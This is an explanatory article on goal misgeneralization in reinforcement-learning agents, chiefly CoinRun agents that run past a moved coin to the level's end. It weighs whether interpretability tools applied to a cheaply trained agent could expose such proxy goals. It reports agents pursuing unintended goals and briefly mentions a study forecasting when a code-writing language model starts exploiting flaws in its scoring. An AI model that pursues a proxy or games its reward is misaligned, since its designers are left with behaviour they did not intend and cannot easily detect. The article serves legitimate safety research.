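# Inspecting cheaply trained agents to find proxy goals before a full training run

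## Proxy goals and the idea of inspecting a cheap agent first

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, gets past obstacles and monsters, and collects a single coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to measure how well game-playing programs cope with levels they have never seen. It has since become a standard illustration of a different problem. Programs trained on CoinRun play it well, but if somebody moves the coin away from the right-hand end, they tend to run past it to the end of the level.

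Finding a flaw like that costs little in a small game but may cost a great deal after a long training run. One proposal is therefore to train a small version of the program first, or train one only briefly, then look inside it for signs of the wrong goal and change the training levels before paying for the full run. This proposal rests on several assumptions, which researchers have mostly tested one at a time.

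### What happened in CoinRun

These agents are trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen), takes an action such as a jump, and may receive a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, which training adjusts over millions of steps so that it collects more reward. The training method behind the CoinRun results splits the agent into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learns from those estimates.

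The only reward in CoinRun comes from reaching the coin. A level ends when the character dies, when it reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A generator builds each level from a number called a seed (this is procedural generation), so training can draw on billions of different levels. Cobbe and colleagues wanted that many levels because agents overfit. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000 training levels.

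The designers of the game had thought hard about generalization, but their test levels came from the same generator as their training levels, and that generator always put the coin on the far right. The test scores therefore couldn't distinguish an agent that heads for the coin from one that heads right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with the coin in its usual place, against the end wall, and then tested them on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

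In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. On 50,000 levels with moved coins, their agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. A crude baseline that randomly alternated between moving right, right and up, and right and down got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Watching the agent play showed that it wasn't pursuing the coin. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

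### Goal misgeneralization

The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, which in CoinRun is reaching the coin. Getting to the right-hand end is a proxy goal, another goal that the agent pursues because it coincided with reward during training. Goal misgeneralization is the resulting failure, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

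A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order, and that learned during training to follow an expert partner. When the experimenters turned its visual input upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization, and it earned a much worse score than standing still would have.

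Langosco and colleagues give a formal version. Take the path $\tau$ that a policy follows in the new environment and compute its probability in two ways. The first assumes a goal-directed agent and averages over candidate reward functions $R$, each with a prior weight $\eta(R)$:

$$p_{agent}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

The second, $p_{device}(\tau)$, averages in the same way over "devices", meaning policies treated as fixed rules with no goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{agent}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{device}(\tau)$ on average. In a small gridworld, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture (lower means more probable), so it counts as goal-directed. For a policy that got stuck, the figures were 72 and 69, so it does not. Langosco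 and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and in practice people judge by watching what the policy does.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to achieve that goal. They say explicitly that their definition does not require the network to contain any representation of a goal. This is a sensible way to define a behavioural failure, but it makes the goal harder to find by looking inside the network, because an agent can behave exactly as if it were seeking the right-hand wall without any single internal signal that represents the wall.

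Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for the problem to arise. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn capabilities that carry over to new situations, rather than just memorize moves. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but that doesn't guarantee the agent will learn the proxy. Whether it does depends on what is easy to learn with the given network and training method.

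Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy uses simpler features or is achieved more often. Their Keys and Chests game shows the second case. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, and it trains in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in levels with twice as many keys as chests, it goes out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it has no use for.

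### Why more variety does not fix it by itself

Randomizing the training environment can fail to prevent a proxy goal if the variation doesn't separate the proxy from the intended goal. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout, obstacles and difficulty, but none of that variation distinguished "go to the coin" from "go right". Moving the coin did, and moving it in as few as 2% of training levels was enough for a large improvement.

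*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this point. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls clearly short on the intended one, and non-distinguishing if every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the intended one. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, and training stops once the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training can stop with that policy. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not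 how likely it is. Still, it explains why training on a hundred thousand CoinRun levels did not help. The coin was always at the end, so $\alpha$ was zero, and adding more levels of the same kind would not have changed that.

So the designer has to vary the right environment factor, meaning the right one of the settings that can be changed in the training environment. The coin's position looks like an obvious candidate in hindsight, but other cases are less obvious. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a gridworld where monsters chase it and shields protect against them. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, in preference to apples. Training with 100-step episodes fixed this. The factor that mattered was episode length,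 which a designer looking for suspicious objects on the screen would probably have missed.

A proxy goal in the old video game Pong went unnoticed for much longer. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the paddle are more than 99% correlated. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained on Pong track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. When they made the opponent invisible but left it in play, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Researchers had been testing such agents on Pong for about a decade, and according to Delfosse and colleagues, nobody had known that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

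An agent's settled behaviour can also create correlations that the designer never put into the environment, as *Bad Habits* (2023) describes. For example, once an agent always takes the same route, elapsed time reliably indicates where it is, so the agent can choose its actions by the time and stop attending to its surroundings.

Shortcuts of this kind are rules that work on the training data and fail when a correlation in that data breaks. To see how common they are, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games in ways that mostly make them easier, such as stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game. On 15 games with one alteration each, human players' scores rose in 13, while the most robust of the standard agents lost more than half its score in 10. A lower score does not show which shortcut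 the agent used, or whether its goal or only its competence failed. Researchers must also think of each alteration before they can test it.

When the designer doesn't know which proxy goal the agent might learn, Abdel Sadek and colleagues favour letting an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible play. In theory this guarantees protection against the proxy goal, and in their experiments it worked better than plain randomization, though not always. It still needs a generator that can produce levels where the proxy and intended goals differ, and a reward that is correct on those levels. Looking inside the agent is another way to learn what to vary in training.

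### Four assumptions

The literature has no settled name for a small or briefly trained agent made to be inspected before the full run. "Pilot agent" is a label used here, and not an established term. The proposal to use one works only if four things are true:

1. The pilot agent learns the proxy goal that the full run would learn.
2. The tools for reading neural networks reveal that proxy.
3. Somebody can match the feature found inside the network to an environment factor.
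4. Varying that factor removes the proxy goal without installing another.

Each can fail while the others hold.

A briefly trained pilot agent may not resemble the agent that a full run would produce. It may lack the robust capabilities that goal misgeneralization requires, and then it has no coherent goal to find. Or it may have a goal that longer training would change. In another gridworld of Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At its first peak of performance, the agent usually chopped down every tree on the map. Much later, it learned to leave enough standing. Anyone who inspected it at the first peak would have diagnosed a goal that the finished agent did not have. Evidence from language models is more encouraging. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that small models' predictions can correlate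 highly with those of large ones even on tasks where the small models do no better than guessing, though the correlation is weaker on some tasks.

Inspection tools can miss a proxy even when the agent has learned one. Delfosse and colleagues examined importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's decision, for ordinary neural agents playing Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a reasonable person would have wrongly concluded that the agent was watching the ball. The findings can also depend on which part of the agent is inspected, since the actor and the critic of a single CoinRun agent had learned different proxies.

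Matching a feature to an environment factor is a separate problem. If the agent relies on a correlation that its own habits created, the environment may have no setting that corresponds to it. Even in Pong, where the proxy is easy to name, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects that the agent receives, rather than varying the opponent's behaviour in training. They could do this because they had built the agent to work from such a list, which an agent that works from raw pixels doesn't have.

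A designer might try to fix the proxy goal in CoinRun by moving the coin around the level but always leaving it beside a wall, as in the original. Going right would then stop earning reward, but going to a wall might earn nearly as much as before.

Some of these failures would be harder to notice than others. If the designer varies the wrong factor or swaps one proxy for another, training a second pilot agent on the changed levels can reveal the mistake with little compute. But if the pilot agent does not share the full run's proxy, the designer finds nothing during inspection and goes ahead reassured, and only the full run can reveal the error.

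### How much of this anyone has tried

No published study appears to carry out every step of this process on neural agents. The closest one uses decision trees, which a person can read as a sequence of yes-or-no questions. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained such a tree on a gridworld where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree contained little more than two rules. One was to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and the other was not to step into lava. Marton and colleagues then built levels with the goal and the lava in random places, and the agent got stuck, as the tree had led them to expect. When they retrained it on randomized levels, the new tree contained rules for recognizing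 the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved those levels.

Marton and colleagues thus read a proxy off the policy, matched it to a factor and trained it away. But the gridworld was designed to provoke misgeneralization, so the right factor was not hard to guess, and a tree can be read without the imperfect tools that a neural network requires. There was also no larger run to test whether inspecting the first tree could predict a later agent's proxy. Two results hint that it might. Marton and colleagues report that less readable kinds of policy got stuck in the same way. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues spotted the paddle shortcut in an agent built for inspection, and ordinary pixel-based agents then failed the same test. In both cases the proxy carried over from a readable agent to a less readable one, but this does not show that a proxy would carry over from a cheaply trained agent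 to an expensive one.

Other work covers parts of this process. In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) test a finished neural agent before deployment by forcing individual features of a situation to new values, which breaks their correlation with the rest. They then check whether a policy trained without certain features would have done better. Their method starts from a list of features the designer already has. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) comes closer to a loop, since it identifies the environmental features behind a navigation agent's failures, generates training environments around them and trains the same agent further. However, it relies on observed failures rather than on inspecting the internals of a cheaply trained agent.

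Two recent studies forecast the results of training without inspecting an agent for proxy goals. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a few smaller training runs to predict when a language model learning to write code will start mainly exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) predicts which objects a maze agent will pursue from the sequence of tasks it trained on. Interpretability studies of game agents inspect the agents but don't make forecasts. Most of the agents they inspect were fully trained, so the studies can show whether a proxy goal is legible inside a network, but they provide no evidence that a cheap run would have contained it.

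## Attribution and feature visualization on a CoinRun agent

One of these fully trained agents plays CoinRun itself. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained it for about 2 billion time steps, ten times as long as Armstrong and colleagues trained theirs, then tried to identify which objects it recognized and how each one affected its estimates. An agent trained for that long can't show what a pilot agent would contain, but it does show how well the tools work when a network contains plenty to find. The team also retrained the agent on much smaller sets of levels, and those results are relevant to inspecting a pilot agent.

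The network takes one 64 by 64 pixel frame at a time and has no memory, so this version of the game shows the character's speed in the top left corner of the screen. Five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, feed into dense layers that combine the results. The last layer outputs nine numbers that set the action probabilities and a tenth, the value, which is the critic's estimate of future reward. The actor and critic share every layer except the last. Since the coin is the only source of reward, the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for every step it takes. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

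Hilton and colleagues focused on the third convolutional layer because they found it much harder to name features in the others. It has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers that measure how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place on the screen. To make the network easier to interpret, they had cut an existing design from 12 convolutional layers to 5, which gathered the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several. A designer could simplify a pilot agent's network in the same way, but it would then be a different kind of network from the one in the full run.

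### Dividing the value among activations

Attribution divides a network's output among its inputs or internal activations to show what contributed. Let $A(x)$ be the activations of the chosen layer when the agent receives frame $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network's computation of the value, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. A simple method multiplies each activation by the gradient of $F$ at $A(x)$, which is the rate at which the value changes as that activation changes.

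This goes wrong when the response levels off. Suppose the value rises by one percentage point as an activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 2, the gradient is zero, so its attribution is zero, although the value would be one percentage point lower without it.

Integrated gradients, the method that Hilton and colleagues used, avoids this by scaling all the activations up together from zero to their actual level and averaging the gradient along the way:

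$$\text{attribution}(x) = \left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each averaged gradient is multiplied by the corresponding activation, which gives every channel at every position its own attribution value. In practice, the average was taken over gradients at ten points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$.

These numbers add up to the right total. Define $g(\alpha) = F(\alpha A(x))$, the value when the activations are at a fraction $\alpha$ of their actual level. By the chain rule,

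$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha A(x))\, A_i(x)$$

The components of the attribution add up to the integral of this sum from 0 to 1, which is $g(1) - g(0)$, or $V(x) - F(0)$. The method therefore accounts for all of the difference between the value on this frame and the value at zero activation. Hilton and colleagues read positive components as good news for the agent and negative ones as bad news.

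A correct total doesn't guarantee a sensible division, because another path from zero to $A(x)$ would give the same total but might split it differently. The starting point is also a choice, and Hilton and colleagues chose zero partly because $F(0)$ was of the same order as the agent's average value. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, argues that the starting point should produce a neutral prediction, which for a numerical estimate means the overall average. By that standard, zero was a reasonable approximation. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations*, object to fixed starting points in general, because a constant colour or a blurred image brings in assumptions about colour or texture that don't match the model's behaviour. Starting from zero inside the network avoids assumptions about colour, but the layer's activations may never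 all be zero during play.

The split also depends on treating each channel as a unit, but a meaningful feature might be a mixture of several channels. Hilton later wrote a note on attribution that does not depend on using channels as the axes, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) cites it.

### From channels to named objects

Even with only 32 channels, one number per channel per position is too much for a person to look at. Hilton and colleagues reduced it with non-negative matrix factorization. They sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play and arranged the attributions in a large table $M$, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. The method then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to the original:

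$$M \approx WH, \qquad W \geq 0,\; H \geq 0$$

Each row of $H$ is a fixed combination of channels, treated as one feature, and $W$ gives the amount of each feature at each position. $H$ has only a few rows, so the 32 channels are reduced to, say, 4 or 8 features. No entry can be negative, so features can add to one another but can't cancel out. Attributions can be negative, so the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

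They also tried factoring the activations, but using attributions worked better when they wanted only a few features, because it favours channels that affect the value over channels that merely respond to something. Most of the resulting features were close to single channels. This method ranks features by their effect on the critic, so anyone looking for proxy goals could lose a feature at this stage if it matters only to the actor.

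Hilton and colleagues named each feature by collecting the frames and positions where it was strongest, cutting out the surrounding patches and looking for what they had in common. Some patches clearly showed coins or buzzsaws, the stationary obstacles that the character must dodge. Others were harder to label, and the team's labels for them include "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". When they repeated the search separately for each position on the screen, they found that the coin feature also responded to the speed indicator when the character was moving right at full speed, which the short label doesn't cover. The examples also all come from ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the end, and more careful labelling can't remove that limit.

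The finished display marks the objects in each frame that raise or lower the value, and the team used it to diagnose particular mistakes. In one failed level, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent had no memory, so it jumped too far to the right and couldn't correct itself when the buzzsaw reappeared. In another case, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin.

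### Why generated images were no help

Feature visualization can also generate its own examples by gradient ascent. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the activation of a chosen neuron or group of neurons. This works well on networks that classify photographs, but on the CoinRun agent it gave comparable pictures only for the first layer. Later layers produced only featureless clouds of colour.

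Hilton and colleagues tried several ways to improve the feature visualizations. They varied how much the image shifted between steps, penalized extreme colours and changed the quantity to maximize. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated character and object graphics, added noise to the images, and briefly tried training against deliberately misleading inputs. None of this noticeably helped.

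Their explanation is that CoinRun requires very little visual ability. An agent can recognize a buzzsaw or a coin from a small arrangement of pixels. Such shortcuts work on the narrow range of images the game produces, but gradient ascent searches all possible images, where the same shortcuts respond unpredictably. The attributions are concentrated, which fits this explanation. In one frame, the ten largest combinations of position and feature made up more than 80% of the total absolute attribution.

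In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) describes a similar problem with networks trained to predict CoinRun's reward. After 8 steps of adjusting a high-scoring pair of frames, the predicted reward was 50 and the area around the character and the coin had become fuzzy. After 128 steps, the predicted reward was 1,401 and random-looking pixels covered nearly everything.

This failure matters for the search for proxies because generated images are not tied to the training levels. In principle, they could show a coin without a wall beside it, or a wall without a coin, depending on which the network responds to. Examples from ordinary play can't do that.

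### Testing the labels by editing the network

A feature can look like a buzzsaw detector without having much to do with how the agent avoids buzzsaws. To check, Hilton and colleagues removed features from the network and measured what happened. This is a form of ablation, carried out in the weights. If $v$ is the direction of the feature among the 32 channels, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

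turns $v$ into zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They multiplied the next layer's weights by $P$, so that this layer computed its output as if the feature were absent. Since most features were close to single channels, the edit was nearly the same as disconnecting one channel.

They made one agent blind to buzzsaws in this way and another blind to enemies moving left, and tested each on 10,000 levels. They also tested the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent failed, by the object that caused the failure.

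| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had the predicted effects and almost no others, which is good evidence that the labels were correct. The one visible side effect was more collisions with enemies moving right, which makes sense because enemies can change direction. The results also show that features found through the critic's estimates mattered to the actor, at least for these hazards.

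But removing the buzzsaw feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Its failure rate rose by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 32 when the buzzsaws were invisible. Repeating the procedure produced about 50% blindness before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the display had not shown. Similarly, a pilot agent may still use a proxy after the proxy feature is removed, through a channel that nobody has labelled.

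Hilton and colleagues did not report a similar edit for the coin. Counting failed levels would have been a poor way to judge one, because on ordinary levels an agent that always heads right collects the coin even if it cannot recognize coins.

### Fewer training levels, less readable features

In the main experiment, the agent trained on a steady supply of new levels. Hilton and colleagues also trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels and found its features much harder to interpret. The agent's value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as though the agent had memorized how many steps were left, and the features behind the estimate picked out irrelevant background objects.

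They had already noticed that the original agent's readable layer was the one that located objects, whose layout CoinRun's generator randomizes. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers seemed to consist mostly of memorized colour arrangements. Its rules are few and simple, and the later layers mixed objects together in ways that were hard to decipher.

From this they formed the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to develop readable features at some level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data varies enough at that level. They base the "only if" part on the idea that training doesn't push a network to learn general features when memorizing is enough. They are less sure of the "if" part, because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

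To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features of every agent, without being shown how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. For each number of levels, the table shows the two agents' average result on unseen levels and the average of the four sets of ratings.

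| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

The overall trend is clear, but the individual ratings are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues note that the raters could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value curve, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which introduces some selection bias. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment also changed interpretability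 and generalization together, so it can't show which depends on the other.

A pilot agent trained on few levels may be too hard to interpret. This would not show in its training score, because every agent in the experiment completed more than 99% of its training levels. The problem is easy to avoid in CoinRun, where generating a new level takes only a new seed. The designer can reduce time steps or network size and keep the full variety of levels. Where people have to build each level by hand, the levels themselves may be the main expense. The experiment varied only the number of levels, so it did not test whether an agent trained briefly on many levels would be interpretable.

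In a small study, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five kinds of CoinRun agent on just 10 levels for 1 million steps and mapped the screen areas that influenced them. Each agent took eight or nine hours to train on a consumer graphics card. The maps gradually settled on platform edges and collectable items in an agent rewarded for reaching situations it could not predict, but stayed diffuse in a standard agent that scored poorly throughout. These results look more hopeful than Hilton and colleagues' at 100 levels, but the evidence is weak because Pandev judged the maps by eye and did not alter the game to check whether the highlighted objects affected what the agents did.

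The hypothesis also suggests that proxy goals could be hard to find. If readable features need variation in training, the network's treatment of anything that never varied, such as the coin's position relative to the end of the level, should be hard to read. Hilton and colleagues could find a coin feature because coins appear in many different layouts, but nothing in those levels would have trained the network to represent the coin and the end of the level as separate goals.

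### Evidence on the hypothesis since 2020

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on game agents. The closest recent evidence concerns networks that process photographs. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared two image classifiers trained on labelled pictures with four foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that usually learn from much larger and more varied datasets. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders, showed people examples of each feature, and asked them to click where it would appear in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, people scored 86 for the larger classifier and between 71 and 80 for the four foundation models, which were all the same size as that classifier.

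The foundation models' results suggest that variety alone doesn't make features readable, but the comparison isn't clean because the models also differed in what they were trained to do. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between interpretability and performance on other tasks, so the close match between readability and generalization in CoinRun may not hold elsewhere. They also asked other participants to describe features in words and say how confident they were. Confidence was highest for the model that came last on the clicking task, which is a reason for caution about any study, including the one on CoinRun, in which researchers judge for themselves whether a feature makes sense.

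Evidence from language models also suggests that variety is not the only thing that affects how interpretable a model is. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that had been trained to show the same unusual behaviour to the same degree, but with different training methods and data. Interpretability tools uncovered the behaviour much more easily in some models than in others. Models trained on synthetic data were consistently harder to interpret than models trained on data from outside sources, though the study included only a limited number of them. A pilot agent and a fully trained agent could therefore share a proxy goal that is easier to find in one than in the other.

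### When the coin and the wall share the credit

Hilton and colleagues sometimes got attributions with the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. Their best guess was that correlations in the training levels caused this, and they illustrated it with a toy example. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could produce this rise by adding 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall.

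Write $c = 1$ when the coin is in view and $w = 1$ when the wall is, with 0 otherwise, and let the value be

$$V = b + pc + qw$$

In training, the coin and the wall come into view together, so $c = w$ and the only requirement is $p + q = 2$. Both of the network's options satisfy it, as does $p = 0$, $q = 2$, where the coin contributes nothing. Training does not favor any of these solutions over the others.

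For a function this simple, integrated gradients assigns exactly $p$ to the coin and $q$ to the wall, so it describes each network correctly, but a person can still misinterpret the numbers. With 3 and −1, the wall only corrects an overestimate, but a person could think the network treats walls as a bad sign. Later researchers found that this same agent ignores a coin placed somewhere else, but a person who saw 1 and 1 would naturally conclude from the coin's positive attribution that the agent is after the coin.

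The networks differ only when the coin and the wall appear separately. The coin alone raises the value by 1 point in the first network and 3 in the second. The wall alone raises it by 1 point in the first and lowers it by 1 in the second. So attribution can suggest which objects to separate, but finding out what the agent does without one of them requires testing it on an altered level.

### Newer attribution methods for game agents

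Some recent work builds such alterations into the method. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the attribution over each object's pixels and average it over a fixed set of frames. They then change the game to test whether the result predicts behaviour. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, agents trained with two of four standard algorithms had about 60% of their attribution on the bricks by the end of training, compared with about 20% for the other two. Changing the bricks' colour severely reduced the first group's performance and barely affected the others. Changing the colour of the score display and a wall, which had received little attribution, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

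The same method found something close to a proxy goal in agents playing a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. It assigned some attribution to that ball, and when a test forced the agents to choose between the two balls, they sometimes chose the unrewarded one.

Checks like these remain rare. Beylier and colleagues cite an earlier finding that researchers had verified only 7% of interpretability claims by experiment. Their method requires someone to list the objects in advance, so it would have worked for the opponent's paddle in Pong but could not have found the effect of episode length on Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent.

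Other methods explain the agent's actions instead of its value, so they don't rely on the critic. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues train a second network to find a small part of the screen that is enough to make the agent choose the same action, while the rest of the screen should not favor any action. On Super Mario Bros, a game much like CoinRun, the method reproduced the agent's choices with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 16.9% for two older methods that blur or alter one part of the screen at a time. Because it highlights areas of the screen, it may not separate a coin from a wall it touches.

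*ReShap* (2026) applies SHAP, which assigns credit to each feature by comparing a model's output with and without it, to Atari agents and uses the results to build simpler policies that people can read. One of its Ms. Pac-Man agents chose the same action throughout the recorded play, so almost nothing received any attribution. A pilot agent whose training stopped too early could give an equally empty result. If it has learned only to hold down the right arrow, its action doesn't depend on the screen, and watching it play would reveal more than attribution would.

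## Why attribution did not show that the agent ignores the coin

Hilton and colleagues labelled their agent's features in a display and published it with the agent's weights, so other researchers could run the same network. The display included a coin feature with positive attribution, and nothing in it suggested that the agent would leave a coin behind. The team that had moved the coin in its own experiments then tested the published agent in the altered levels. It behaved just like theirs, going past the coin to the end of the level unless it ran into the coin by accident.

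The conditions were fairly favorable to inspection. The agent was strong, many of its features were readable, and edits to the network had confirmed two of the labels. The proxy goal was also about as simple as a proxy goal can be. Hilton and colleagues were not looking for one, and they had warned that attributions need careful interpretation. But a designer who inspected a pilot agent with the same display would have found no reason to change the levels.

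### Repeating the attribution with moved coins

The team also applied the published tools to levels where the coin had been moved, and there the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. On ordinary levels, a single feature had picked out coins. When the team extracted a new set of features from frames of the altered levels, coins appeared among the top examples of several features, together with buzzsaws in some and coloured ground in others, and none seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. The team considered this somewhat inconclusive. Plotting the critic's estimate over one whole run gave a clearer result. The estimate may have risen a little in response to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

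Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but raised several problems with the new attributions. One was that the published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from a later version in a collection of games called Procgen. The Procgen version lacks the squares that show the character's speed, so the coin's position was not the only thing that had changed. This could matter for the coin feature in particular, because that feature also responded to one of those squares. The agent's behaviour is less open to this doubt, because Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on the Procgen version and those agents ran past the coin too.

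Another problem was that the team had used the altered levels both to choose which features to display and to compute their attributions, so the original coin feature might still have had some effect on the value, but too little to be selected. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and computing the attributions on altered ones. If the coin feature's attribution then fell, either the early layers were responding less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers were giving that response less weight.

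Hilton also pointed out that features are labelled from their most extreme examples. A feature that responds only slightly to coins may still have a coin in most of its top examples. Something similar had probably happened with the feature labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", whose examples all contained buzzsaws even though it often responded to platforms without any. When repeating an attribution on altered levels, it is therefore better to change one thing at a time and keep the original set of features.

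### What the critic valued and what the actor did

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's outputs without relying on feature labels. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps from the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to each pixel. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The signs of the attributions were hard to interpret (buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value), so they looked only at the sizes. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin. Only the comparison of images showed that the coin made no measurable difference.

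Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would normally be. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An actor with the same preference as the critic would have stayed by the wall, or come back after passing through. They concluded that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

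In training the level ended at the wall, so the actor had no experience of what to do there once the coin was gone. Going through might be a habit rather than a goal. Either way, anyone who used the critic's estimates to predict the agent's behaviour would have been wrong. Langosco and colleagues note that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. A designer could then inspect the critic, find nothing wrong, and still have an agent with a proxy goal.

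### How the coin came to look important

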